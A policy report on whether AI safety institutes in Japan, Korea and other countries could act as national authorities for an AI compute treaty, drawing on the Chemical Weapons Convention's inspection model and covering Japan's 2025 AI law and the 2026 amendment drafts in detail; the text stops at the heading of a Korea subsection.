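# Japanese, Korean, Singaporean, Canadian and Indian AI institutes as potential treaty authorities

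## What a treaty's national authority does, and what an AI treaty would ask of one

A national authority is the body that a state names to carry out a treaty at home and to deal with the international organisation that runs the treaty. Treaties that cover private industry need such bodies because an international organisation cannot order a company to report what it makes or fine it for a false report. Only the state can do that, under its own law. Researchers have recently proposed international agreements that would limit or monitor the training of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and send inspectors to check compliance. Every member of such an agreement would need a national authority for AI. Japan, Korea, Singapore, Canada and India each have a government-backed institute, or a network of research bodies, that tests AI models and studies their risks. Those institutes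 and the ministries behind them are the obvious candidates.

As of October 2026 no AI treaty with inspections is in force, so any view of an institute's fitness is a judgement about duties that nobody has yet imposed. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) provides a working model of the job. In force since 1997, it bans chemical weapons and opens the civilian chemical industry to international inspectors, and all five countries have authorities for it. The CWC is probably a better guide to a national authority's daily work than the nuclear comparison that writers on AI often make, as in Krawec's (2026) *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, which goes through the tools of the International Atomic Energy Agency one by one. Like most companies that train AI models, most chemical plants are private, make ordinary commercial products and have trade secrets to protect.

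### The Chemical Weapons Convention at home

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, runs the Convention, and its permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat, includes the inspectors. Article VII, on national implementation, requires each state to forbid people and companies on its territory from doing anything the Convention forbids the state itself to do. The state must back this ban with criminal penalties and extend them to its nationals abroad. It can hardly do this without an enabling law, a domestic statute that turns a treaty's duties into duties for firms and powers for officials. Paragraph 4 also requires each state to "designate or establish a National Authority to serve as the national focal point" for dealings with the OPCW and other states.

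Paragraph 4 calls only for a focal point, which need not be the body that gathers data from firms, enters plants or prosecutes. Those tasks fall to "each State Party", which may assign them to any body it chooses. The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), a paper on national implementation, treats the statute and the designation as a baseline that states are expected to go well beyond. The OPCW's *National Implementation Framework* gives the example of trade in listed chemicals, where enforcing the rules requires trade regulations and cooperation among several agencies.

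Article VI covers industry. States keep the right to make and use toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes, and in return they accept checks. The Convention sorts the relevant chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 is the strictest, and a state may hold no more than one tonne of its chemicals in total. Schedules 2 and 3 contain chemicals that industry uses, often in thousands of tonnes for those in Schedule 3. Each state must declare its relevant chemicals and plants within 30 days of the Convention's entry into force for it, file new declarations every year, and give inspectors access to the plants. The Technical Secretariat must avoid undue intrusion into peaceful chemical activity.

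### A routine inspection from declaration to report

A routine inspection is a visit to a declared site that needs no suspicion of wrongdoing. Thiodiglycol, a Schedule 2 chemical, is used in inks and dyes but can also be used to make mustard gas. For chemicals of its class, a state must declare any site that handles more than one tonne a year, and sites above ten tonnes are open to inspection. A plant that uses 15 tonnes a year must therefore be declared and can be inspected. For the most tightly controlled entry on Schedule 2, the limits are one kilogram and ten kilograms.

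The firm sends a declaration to its national authority, which passes it on to the OPCW as part of the state's own filing. The declaration lists the owner, the location down to the building, the plant's main activities and capacity, the quantities of the chemical and what the firm used it for. Figures for the past year must reach the OPCW within 90 days of the year's end, and plans for the coming year at least 60 days before it starts. If the firm decides in June to add a production run, the OPCW must hear of it five days before the run begins. The authority therefore needs the firm's figures before each of these deadlines, and a way to get them from a firm that is late or unwilling.

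The Technical Secretariat picks sites so that the exact date of a visit is unpredictable, and it makes at most two routine visits to any one site in a year. The state gets at least 48 hours' notice before the team reaches the plant. It must acknowledge the notice within one hour, so in practice somebody is on duty at night and at weekends. The notice names the inspectors, but the state can object to individuals only before it receives the notice. A state-appointed escort may accompany the team from the airport, where officials may check that the inspectors' equipment matches the approved list. Officials must help the team reach the plant within 12 hours of landing. The inspectors have the immunities of diplomats, and nobody may search their papers or samples.

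At the plant, managers brief the team for at most three hours. The inspection may last up to 96 hours, or longer if both sides agree. The inspectors choose what to look at. They compare production records with the declaration, interview employees with state officials present, and ask for samples to test for undeclared chemicals. They are checking that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals there, that the declared quantities are right, and that none of the thiodiglycol has gone to a forbidden use.

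Many of the rules protect the firm. Plant staff or state officials take the photographs. They also take the samples unless they agree otherwise, and the state may keep a portion of each sample. The inspectors may not operate the plant. State officials may object to a question as irrelevant, though the team may record the refusal. Access to other parts of the site follows a facility agreement, which the state and the OPCW normally conclude within 90 days of the first inspection. Without one, access follows "managed access" rules, which let a site shield sensitive items.

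Within 24 hours of finishing, the team reviews its preliminary findings with the people responsible for the site and with the state's representative, who countersigns them. The final report follows within 10 days. The state may comment, and the report and any comments go to the OPCW's Director-General within 30 days of the inspection. The report is confidential and covers both the facts relevant to compliance and how well the state cooperated. If the national authority's cooperation fell short, the Director-General asks the state for an explanation. Any remaining doubts go to the Executive Council, a body of member states.

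Schedule 3 sites face lighter inspections, with 120 hours' notice and visits of no more than 24 hours. A state that has declared *n* sites, counting these and a residual class of other chemical plants, receives at most 3 + 0.05*n* inspections of them a year, and never more than 20. The limit is eight for a country with 100 sites and reaches 20 at 340 sites. The cap matters to a small authority because the authority then knows in advance the most escorts it could need.

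### What the AI proposals would require of states

Proposals for something similar in AI are recent. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) offered a draft for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and noted that few concrete drafts existed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is much more detailed, with draft articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. MIRI is a research group that thinks AI far beyond human ability could wipe out humanity, and the agreement's limits are severe, as one would expect from that premise. The paper acknowledges that the political will is absent and that many of its numbers are guesses.

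Two other teams studied what states would be able to verify, but drafted no treaty text. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is a working paper for the research institute RAND, released before any formal peer review. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) comes from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

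Computation is the main thing to monitor in all these proposals. Engineers measure the computation in a training run, the process that gives a model its abilities, in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a model falls under a rule. Scher and colleagues would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, somewhat less than some developers were already using in 2025. Before starting a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the state would have to report it and provide the training code, the data and an estimate of the total computation. Inspectors from the United States and China at the facility would then have to approve the run in writing.

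The same draft would also require any cluster with more capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a facility that the state has declared. An owner who stays below this limit could not train a model of the forbidden size in any useful time. One H100 performs about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second, so 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10^16. At full speed they would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24, and real runs are slower.

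The table sets the draft beside the Convention's rules for a Schedule 2 plant.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| First declaration | within 30 days | chip register within 120 days |
| Updates | yearly | at least every 90 days |
| Planned activity | 60 days ahead, 5 days for additions | report before each run, which then needs approval |
| Movement of goods | yearly totals of imports and exports | 14 days' notice of each chip transfer, which then needs approval |
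| Travel time to a site | 12 hours from a point of entry | 12 hours from an international airport |
| Presence on site | up to 96 hours per visit | continuing access to the chips, at least at first |

The right-hand column describes a heavier job. A chemical authority compiles yearly figures and waits for visits, whereas an AI authority under this draft would process approvals all year round. It would also have many declarants, because a university department or a mid-sized company may well own half a million dollars' worth of processors without thinking of itself as an AI developer. Baker and colleagues set a far higher threshold, at thousands of high-end chips working for several months, and suggest that a practical limit might be higher still. Many countries would then have only a handful of sites to declare. Harack and colleagues give a reason for a lower threshold, since they assume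 as a precaution that developers will learn to spread a training run over several small data centres with little loss of efficiency. The size of staff a national authority needs depends more on the number of sites to be declared than on anything else in the proposals.

Somebody then has to check what the firms declare. Baker and colleagues say the verifier must establish that the declared computing was what the firm claims, and that there was no undeclared computing in known or hidden data centres. They describe six ways of doing this: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors that record such things as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence gathering. The human methods could start with little preparation, but they think the technical ones will remain open to circumvention until much more research is done.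 Harack and colleagues similarly rate rules on data-centre computation as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. One scheme they describe would need special verification hardware in the data centres, plus a separate data centre that both sides trust to run the checks.

The chemical comparison is weakest here. A chemist with approved equipment can test a sample on site, within a four-day visit, for a substance that should not be there. There is no equally settled test for what a chip computed last month. Scher and colleagues would fill this gap by giving inspectors standing physical access to the machines, and they believe such a scheme could work now. If they are right, an AI authority in its first years would rely less on instruments than on legal powers to obtain records, make visits and conduct interviews.

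Visits to AI developers also put more at risk, because a data centre's secrets include the trained model itself, a file that a thief can copy. Scher and colleagues would forbid inspectors from removing data or storage devices, and would log and supervise their access to training data. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, suggests that verification tools may be able to work without exposing the secrets of states and firms. A brief by the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board raises the same concern. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, the board defines AI verification as the ability to attest independently to how developers trained a system, what it can do and whether they tested its safety properly.

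### Seven duties and four tests

None of these proposals specifies which domestic body should do the work. Baker and colleagues explicitly leave the question out, and Scher and colleagues' articles on training and chips assign almost every duty to "each Party". But comparing the proposals with the Convention makes the duties fairly clear. A national authority for an AI treaty with inspections would have to do the following.

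1. Find who must declare. Firms do not always come forward. A text on the Convention in the legal database Indian Kanoon speaks of collecting data continuously from industrial units "scattered all over the country". For AI, the leads would be chip sales, data-centre permits and electricity use.
2. Compel declarations. This takes a power to compel information: a legal right to demand documents or data, with a penalty for refusal.
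3. Check the declarations technically, by comparing a firm's account of a training run with its logs, its chips and its power consumption.
4. Secure entry for inspectors and escort them. A power of entry is a legal right to go into business premises and examine what is there. The state needs one in reserve for the day when an owner locks the gate on a team that the treaty entitles to come in.
5. Protect trade secrets, both those that firms hand over in declarations and those that inspectors see on site.
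6. Punish refusal and false statements.
7. Deal with the treaty organisation: file the declarations, answer notices within the hour, comment on reports and explain discrepancies.

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the national authority would also need the power to stop a training run, because a state that discovers a run above the thresholds must halt it. A treaty that only required states to make declarations and receive inspectors could do without that power.

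A body's ability to perform these duties depends on its legal basis, powers, staff and independence. Its legal basis is the instrument that created it and gave it its tasks. A body based on a statute is harder to abolish or redirect than one based on a cabinet decision or a budget line, and a treaty partner would want it to outlast a change of government. The body needs powers to compel information and enter premises, backed by penalties, and it matters whether its existing powers cover the owners of computing hardware or were written for some other purpose. It also needs enough staff with the right skills. A body with excellent model testers may still have nobody who can read a data centre's maintenance records or meet a foreign team at the airport on two days' notice.

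Independence here means freedom from a minister's direction, from a mission to promote the industry, and from direction by the firms being checked. A body can have one of these freedoms without the others. Freedom from a minister is the least pressing, because the Convention does not require it and a treaty binds the whole government. It would matter more where the government owns or finances the computing it has to declare. A promotional mission is awkward in any country, because officials whose job is to help an AI industry grow would also have to report abroad any breaches by that industry. An institute that can see new models only with the firms' permission has a reason to stay on good terms with those firms.

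### Authority and technical arm

Governments set up AI safety institutes so that their own experts could find out what AI models can do and how they might fail, and ministers would not have to rely on the developers' word. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and other governments soon followed. The institutes test models, usually with the developer's consent, develop testing methods and advise government. They were not originally meant to carry out inspections or impose penalties. In November 2024 Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to share methods and run joint tests. India was not among the founders. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation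 and Science. It is a forum for cooperation and is not based on a treaty. Baker and colleagues suggest a similarly technical role for such institutes in verification, in which they could fund research and take part in pilot programmes.

An institute that fails the test of powers can still be useful to a treaty, because one body need not pass all four tests. The Convention lets states divide the work, and some do. American law makes the State Department the National Authority and has it act together with an interagency group (OpenJurist, *22 USC 6711*), but the rules that bind American companies come from the Department of Commerce, as Scher and colleagues point out. The OPCW also divides its work. At least two designated laboratories, which have no power to give orders, analyse any sample that has to leave the site.

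A state could arrange its AI authority along the same lines. A ministry or regulator backed by statute would demand the declarations, send officials onto sites and impose the penalties. The institute would be its technical arm, carrying out tests and site work but giving no orders. The ministry would then have to meet the requirements for legal basis and powers, while the institute would have to supply most of the technical staff. Both would have to be independent, since a ministry that promotes the industry can shelve a finding even if the experts who made it are independent.

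If a ministry holds the legal powers and an institute supplies the experts, the statute has to let the ministry pass confidential data to the institute and let the institute's staff enter sites with the officials. If either provision is missing, the officials will have access to material they cannot interpret. The two organisations must also respond together to a notice that may give them only 48 hours. Developers who now voluntarily show an institute their unreleased models may become more guarded once the same experts advise the body that can fine them. How much access a country would lose depends on how much its institute relies on voluntary cooperation today.

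## Japan: an evaluation institute without powers, and a bill that may supply them

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) has some of the experts a treaty authority would need but none of the legal powers, which the Japanese government is now drafting. J-AISI writes guidance and is learning to test models, but it cannot require anything of a company. Neither can the ministers above it, because the AI law that the Diet, Japan's parliament, passed in May 2025 contains no penalties. In November 2026 a government panel outlined an amendment that would let the state demand reports from providers of the most capable AI services and punish those that refuse. Japan could build a treaty authority on such a law, but it would only partly suit a treaty about training runs and computing hardware, because the drafters were concerned with the misuse of AI services for cyberattacks and terrorism.

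### An institute without a statute

An instruction from Prime Minister Fumio Kishida in December 2023 led to J-AISI, which opened two months later. Twelve ministries and agencies and five research and technical bodies take part, according to a presentation J-AISI (2026) published on 1 July. The secretariat sits inside one of the five, the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public corporation under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) and the Digital Agency. A council of the ministries, led by the Cabinet Office, reviews government policy on AI safety. A steering committee under J-AISI's director handles projects. The staff work in three teams, which cover strategy, evaluation and security.

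J-AISI has no statute, and the 2025 AI law does not mention it. Its standing comes from the prime minister's instruction and the government's 2024 innovation strategy, which made it the central institution for AI safety in Japan. The government writes a new strategy every year. A later cabinet could therefore close J-AISI or assign it other work without the Diet's approval, so a treaty partner would have little assurance that it would continue its current work.

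This weakness may be tolerable in a technical arm. A ministry would give the orders, much as Japan's chemical weapons authority does while a separate agency handles the technical work. But the ministry would need the legal power to give those orders, which it lacks under the present law.

### Article 16 and the firms that did not cooperate

Japan's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025) took full effect on 1 September 2025. The English text, on the government site Japanese Law Translation, is short and mostly about encouraging AI. The law sets up a headquarters that includes the prime minister and all other ministers, and requires a national AI plan. Article 13 directs the government to issue guidelines in line with international norms.

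Article 16 directs the government to collect information on AI trends at home and abroad, and to investigate cases in which AI developed or used for a wrongful purpose, or by inappropriate methods, infringed citizens' rights. Based on the results, the government gives companies and research institutes guidance, advice and information, or takes "other necessary measures". Under Article 7, businesses that develop or use AI "must cooperate" with government measures, but a firm that doesn't faces no legal consequence. Another article lets the ministers' headquarters request materials from public bodies and, when particularly necessary, ask anyone else for help, but it cannot compel them to comply.

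The government chose this light design deliberately. In December 2024 the expert panel that prepared the law wanted a legal basis for asking domestic and foreign firms for information, as Jiji Press reported in *AI事業者協力へ法整備 司令塔機能強化、国家戦略も* (2024). The panel also warned that heavy rules could hold back innovation and wanted regulation only where the state could not expect firms to act voluntarily. A summary of its interim report by the AI Strategy Council and its study group (AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会) recommended further study of rules once these first measures were in place.

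Less than two years later, in a draft of 18 November 2026, officials wrote that some businesses had not cooperated with surveys the state had carried out under Article 16. *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026), an article on the news site 日本時事新聞 (Nihon Jiji Shimbun) based on the Cabinet Office's published papers, notes that the draft identified neither the firms nor the surveys. People outside government therefore cannot tell how common this was. If firms decline to answer a survey from the government that promotes their industry, some would presumably also decline to file treaty declarations that end up with a foreign inspectorate.

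Adding a penalty to Article 16 would not be enough to give the state power to require treaty declarations. The article's case analysis starts from an infringement of somebody's rights, whereas a treaty declaration is due on a fixed date even if nothing has gone wrong. The advisers who reviewed the law in October 2026 asked whether the state could demand a report when harm was only likely, and the current wording gave no clear basis even for that.

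### From 31 people towards 200

In a set of slides from early 2026, *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応（AISIの機能強化、AIサミットについて）*, the Cabinet Office (内閣府) counted 31 staff at J-AISI. That figure included people who also held posts at IPA or at the research institute RIKEN, so the number of full-time staff was smaller. J-AISI had received ¥380 million in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024. The slides compare these figures with those of the British institute, which had about 200 staff, some 90 of them specialists, and initial funding of £100 million.

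According to the Cabinet Office, J-AISI lacked the research resources and organisation for technical evaluation, so it had been unable to build evaluation tools or run evaluations itself. With little money and few people, it had produced only guides for companies, such as one on red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Its counterparts abroad had their own test facilities and computing power and examined leading models before release. Some of what J-AISI published came from others. The National Institute of Informatics made a dataset for improving the safety of Japanese-language models, which J-AISI supplied to other countries under its own name. Contractors, including the electronics company NEC, built a tool that automatically checks whether a model produces harmful output. The Cabinet Office added that J-AISI did none of the analysis of hidden backdoors or deliberate malfunctions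 that national security would require.

On 19 December 2025, a subcommittee of the governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) urged the government to model J-AISI on the British institute, and to start by quickly expanding it from about 30 people to 60 (自民党, *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言*, 2025). The same day, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told her ministers to aim for 200, to match Britain. The two targets are compatible if 60 is a first stage, but 200 would only match the British institute's size in September 2025, when its own target was already 300.

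J-AISI's funding increased before its staff did. The supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 provided ¥8.8 billion to strengthen J-AISI, about 23 times the previous year's sum and worth roughly $55 million at the exchange rate of November 2026. The Cabinet Office planned to transfer it to METI on 30 January 2026, and METI would pass it on to IPA. But a supplementary budget is a single payment, and an authority that has to answer inspection notices every year cannot rely on single payments. The LDP therefore wanted regular operating grants from both the Cabinet Office and METI. It also wanted every ministry to second staff, and J-AISI to be free to pay more than civil service salaries. The Cabinet Office took up lasting funding as a medium-term task and considered a legal change that would make it jointly responsible for J-AISI.

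Only part of what J-AISI has since done with the money is publicly visible. The plan was to buy computing power, build a test facility, develop its own evaluation tools, and prepare to examine leading models, AI agents and robots before release. In a separate paper, *ＡＩ法に基づく指針骨子（案）の概要*, the Cabinet Office also expected J-AISI to carry out technical evaluations of models based on the Article 13 guidelines. By July 2026 J-AISI had an evaluation and research team and a security team. Its presentation that month lists guides and guidelines on topics such as data quality and incident response, but includes no evaluation of a particular model and no headcount. The government's draft of 18 November describes J-AISI as carrying out safety evaluations of AI models. This is a more favourable account than the one ten months earlier, but without published results or staff numbers it is hard to know how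 much has changed.

Even a successful expansion would leave a gap for treaty purposes. J-AISI's new capacity is for examining how finished models behave when used or attacked, and none of the spending the Cabinet Office listed was for checking declared training runs. J-AISI could hire data-centre engineers, and its partner institutes may already employ some, but it would have to start this work from scratch.

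### Who stands behind the institute

J-AISI is not independent of ministers. The prime minister sets its target size, she has ordered two ministers to find the staff, and the ministries' council reviews policy. For a treaty, this matters less than the fact that the ministries behind J-AISI also have a mission to promote industry. METI's job is to help Japanese industry grow. The Cabinet Office, which would share control under the plan, administers an AI law whose principles include the international competitiveness of the AI industry. Joint control would add a second body that promotes industry, although it might stop either one from quietly shelving an unwelcome finding.

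The director, Akiko Murakami, is also chief data officer of the insurer Sompo Japan and, since 2025, an executive vice president and group chief data officer of its holding company. J-AISI's July 2026 presentation lists these posts as current. Sompo does not compete with the developers of leading models, so the conflict of interest is smaller than it would be for an executive of an AI laboratory. But the AI law counts a company that uses AI in its business among those that must cooperate with the state, and the proposal by Scher and colleagues would apply the treaty's rules to any owner of more than 16 H100 processors, a threshold a large insurer could pass. A part-time director from industry suits a body that writes guides, but if the institute handled other companies' confidential declarations, Japan would probably have to require a full-time director without outside posts.

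J-AISI's best-documented tie to a developer is its memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models. They signed it on 29 October 2025, the day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Prime Minister Takaichi. They agreed to share information and good practice on evaluating models, to develop tools and benchmarks for measuring capabilities and risks, and to exchange views on where the technology was going. The Cabinet Office's summary mentions no right to see a model before release and no duty to answer questions. At the meeting, Takaichi thanked the company for working with J-AISI and said she hoped it would invest further in Japan, including in a development base. A government may want both cooperation and investment, but a developer in that position knows that the state it reports to also wants its investment.

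The LDP wants developers around the world to commission J-AISI to evaluate their models before release, and it wants more cooperation agreements with leading companies. Such commissions would make J-AISI more dependent on developers' good will, and working for a treaty authority could put that good will at risk. Japan probably has less to lose than Britain, whose institute already has privileged access to leading models.

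### How the amendment took shape

The 2025 law requires the government to review it in light of developments at home and abroad. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office set up a working group to do so, under the government's panel of AI strategy experts. A University of Tokyo professor chairs the working group. The other six members are two academics, two lawyers, the chief executive of the AI company ABEJA and a representative of Keidanren, the main business federation.

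At the first meeting, on 28 October, members said that voluntary information-gathering under Article 16 worked in some places and failed in others. One suggested that it might be time to require certain disclosures by law. Another pointed out that industry-specific laws apply close to the point of use, so nothing governs a model while a company is still developing and experimenting with it. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026), which summarises the minutes, also reports that some members did not want an AI law to cover every risk involving AI. Others feared that firms would hold back if they could not tell whether the law applied to them, or that Japanese firms alone would bear the burden if the state could not enforce the law abroad.

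The officials' first draft followed on 11 November. They divided AI systems into those above and below a certain level of performance, and risks into a few specified ones and all others. They saw a strong need for binding law only where high-performance systems posed specified risks. For those cases, they proposed requiring providers to take safety measures and report to the state, which could recommend measures or order them, with penalties for disobeying an order.

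On 18 November the working group handled a fuller draft by correspondence. The draft would require providers to report serious harm unprompted and to respond when the state requested a report. It would also give J-AISI a larger role and put the institute in a statute for the first time, though officials did not describe the role. They limited the specified risks to serious disruption of society caused by a system behaving unexpectedly or by people misusing AI for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive attacks.

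In the draft, officials called it inappropriate to regulate the development or use of AI as such, and they saw no need to change the policy of promoting it. They rejected direct penalties for what a company does or fails to do in research and use. Under what the draft calls "indirect" penalties, a company would be punished only for defying the authorities. The officials said the rules should naturally apply to any company whose service has a certain level of use in Japan, wherever the company is based. A business that merely builds another company's AI into its own product would generally not have the same duties as the supplier.

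The parent panel presented an outline of the bill on 27 November. Jiji Press reported that the government wanted to finish the bill early and submit it to the Diet. The Argentine outlet Infobae gives more detail in *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA* (2026), but most of it comes from the website Startup Fortune, so the finer points below are less certain than those from the November working papers.

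Suppose a foreign company offers a powerful chatbot with many Japanese users, and people find a way to make it plan attacks on hospital networks. The company would already have to block answers that help with cyberattacks, under technical guidelines that the government could update as models change. It would have to notify the state once it detected serious harm or a concrete risk of it. The deadline is still open, but the outline mentions as reference points the 15 days generally allowed in California and the 72 hours in laws that New York and Illinois plan for 2027. The state could then demand a report. If it found the safeguards inadequate, it would first recommend a correction, then issue an order if the company ignored the recommendation without good reason. The company would face a penalty only if it defied the order or the demand for a report.

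This sequence is slightly gentler than the draft of nine days earlier, in which one passage attached penalties to ignoring a recommendation. The earlier draft's list of contents also included penalties for breaching the duty to report incidents, but the outline, as Infobae describes it, mentions penalties only for refusing to answer a demand. A company might therefore escape penalties for failing to report an incident if nobody had asked about it.

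Which companies the law would cover is also unsettled. The outline combines a service's performance with its number of users in Japan but fixes neither criterion. Training computation is one possible measure of performance. The working group's papers compared the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, above which a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk, with the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California and other American states. A member objected that the computation needed for a given ability will fall, so Japan would also have to measure abilities directly.

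### What the official text leaves open

Press reports have claimed more than the official text does, especially about penalties and inspections. The business newspaper Nikkei reported fines of up to ¥100 million (about $627,000). *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026), published on a small technology site, adds prison terms of up to a year, but accounts of the official text do not support this.

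| | Official outline, as reported | Press reports |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | no amount; the level should follow other Japanese digital laws | up to ¥100 million (Nikkei) |
| Prison | no term reported | up to one year (Faisal) |
| On-site inspection | the government will consider whether it needs the power | possible for firms with weak safeguards (Nikkei) |
| Companies covered | none named | OpenAI and Anthropic (Jiji Press); also Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek (Seoul Economic Daily) |
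| Identity checks on users | not mentioned in the working papers | required for AI with strong hacking abilities (Seoul Economic Daily) |

Inspection matters most for a treaty, and here the difference is wide. The panel had not decided to create a power of entry. If the government creates one, the outline would keep it narrow and protect trade secrets. J-AISI might carry out the technical investigations. Even the stronger version in Nikkei would allow a visit only when weak safeguards are suspected, whereas routine inspections require no suspicion.

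The fine matters less than the headlines suggest. If Nikkei's figure is right, the maximum would be ¥100 million, which is many times the maximum in Korea's AI law but only slightly more than the value of the smallest computing cluster that Scher and colleagues would place under control. The working group's papers give the European maximum as 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A company that spends billions on training could treat ¥100 million as a minor cost. It would probably care more about publicity and the Japanese government's good will, as it does now.

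The government plans to hold a public consultation and submit the bill to the ordinary Diet session of 2027. VOV's *Nhật Bản thúc đẩy sửa đổi Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo*, a report by the Vietnamese state broadcaster, adds that the government will coordinate the details with the governing coalition parties. Akihisa Shiozaki, the deputy minister responsible for AI at the Cabinet Office, told reporters that all the provisions were meant to let the state gather information when necessary or in an emergency. Given that priority, the demand for reports is the part of the bill most likely to survive, and also the part a treaty authority would need first.

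### What the companies asked for

The working group heard from six companies on 11 November: NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions from Japan, as well as Google and the Japanese arms of Anthropic and OpenAI. The Cabinet Office withheld the submissions of Sakana AI and OpenAI.

Anthropic favoured the most regulation. It considered voluntary efforts insufficient and supported clear rules and government oversight, but only for developers of the most advanced models. It proposed binding duties to report serious incidents and to file a risk report every six months, and it wanted one evaluation and one report to be valid in several countries. Google warned against rigid rules and opposed duties that apply before a service is released. It wanted to limit incident reports to events that had actually caused serious damage in Japan, and to hold all companies to the same safety standards, whatever their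 size or home country and whether or not they publish their models' weights. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer of language models, asked the government to demand only the information it needed and not to burden firms excessively over trade secrets. It also feared that the rules would fall only on domestic companies.

The draft of 18 November includes much of what the companies asked for. Officials promised to align the rules with foreign ones, avoid duplicate paperwork, take care with trade secrets and cover foreign services. The working group's members had raised several of these points two weeks before the hearing, so they did not come only from the companies. Google did not get its way on incident reports, since a concrete risk of serious harm is enough to trigger one. The draft also leaves out Anthropic's six-monthly risk reports.

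The absence of regular reports matters more for a treaty than for domestic safety. Regular reports would have accustomed companies and officials to filing on a schedule, and the government could have added a treaty's questions to the form. Under the present outline, the government receives information only after an incident or when it asks. Anthropic's idea that one report should serve several countries is close to what a treaty would do, but a Japanese official would need legal permission to pass such a report on.

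### How far the bill would serve a treaty

If the Diet passed the bill as outlined, Japan would have most of what it needs to punish refusal. Companies, including foreign ones, would face a penalty for ignoring a demand for a report. The accounts of the outline do not mention false answers, but Japanese statutes commonly punish false reports along with missing ones, so the drafters may well add a penalty for them. The government and the Diet would decide the size of the penalty, and a treaty could require a higher one.

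Japan could compel declarations only in part. The demand for reports would be the first power in Japanese AI law to compel information, but the drafters justify it by serious harm that has occurred or may occur. This power probably would not extend to requiring a declaration every 90 days from companies under no suspicion. Japan's reporting threshold could also be too high. Scher and colleagues would have states report training runs of 10^22 FLOP or more, a thousandth of the European figure of 10^25. If Japan adopted the European figure, a run of 10^23 FLOP would be reportable under the treaty but not covered by Japanese law.

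The bill would do little to identify the parties that must make declarations under a treaty. It addresses companies that provide AI services to people in Japan, while a treaty would be concerned with whoever owns the chips or runs the training, and these are often different parties. For example, a data centre in Hokkaido might rent its machines to a foreign developer with no Japanese customers. A treaty organisation would want that site on its list, but the bill might miss it. The bill leaves out services with neither intended users in Japan nor a link to the country, and nobody has yet said whether hardware in Japan counts as a link. The bill might also miss a company that trains a model and never releases it. It would, however, reach an American provider whose computers are all in Texas, so inspectors would have nothing to visit in Japan.

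J-AISI's larger role is promising for the technical checking of declarations, but it is undefined. If J-AISI is given technical investigations, a statute would connect its experts with the state's powers for the first time. The bill would also have to let officials give confidential reports to J-AISI, whose staff include people with second jobs elsewhere in the public sector and would, if the LDP gets what it wants, include secondees from every ministry. The drafts ask the authorities to be careful with trade secrets but contain no rule on sharing a company's secrets with an international organisation. A treaty authority would need such a rule before it could file its first declaration.

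The government has not yet decided whether to let officials enter premises. If it allows this, the power would belong to Japanese officials who suspect a provider of poor safeguards. A law enabling a treaty would have to extend that power to cover routine visits and the owners of data centres, and to let foreign inspectors accompany the officials. This would go far beyond the narrow power that the panel has in mind, although widening an existing power would be easier than winning a first one.

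The outline does not cover dealings with a treaty organisation. The 2025 law tells the government to cooperate internationally and to help write international norms, and J-AISI has counterparts in the network of institutes, but neither arrangement puts an official on duty to answer an inspection notice within the hour. The Cabinet Office seems the natural focal point, since it leads J-AISI's council and is responsible for the AI law. Japan could give the Cabinet Office that role in the treaty's enabling law. A power to halt a training run, which the agreement by Scher and colleagues would require, would be much harder to obtain. The state's orders under the bill would concern the safety measures of a service, and the officials who drafted it rejected regulating AI development as such.

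## Korea: a ministry with inspection powers and an institute named in law

Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, already contains much of what Japan is still drafting. It requires developers of the largest AI systems to report to the Ministry of Science and ICT, lets the ministry's officials enter AI companies' offices, and devotes an article to the country's AI safety institute. A treaty authority could build on these provisions, but they are weaker than they sound. Officials need a suspected breach or a complaint before they may investigate, and a company probably faces no fine just for refusing them entry. The ministry has also promised to use its powers only in serious cases until at least January 2027.

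Some English writers call the Act the AI Framework Act because its full title describes it as a framework act for developing AI and building trust in it. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) follows the Act from the first drafts to the ministry's guidelines. Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, advised the ministry in 2021 not to copy the European Union's approach, and he belongs to the presidential council that now wants the Act amended. He is a reliable guide to what the articles require, but he writes about the ministry's motives as an opponent in the debate.

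### Article 32 and its threshold

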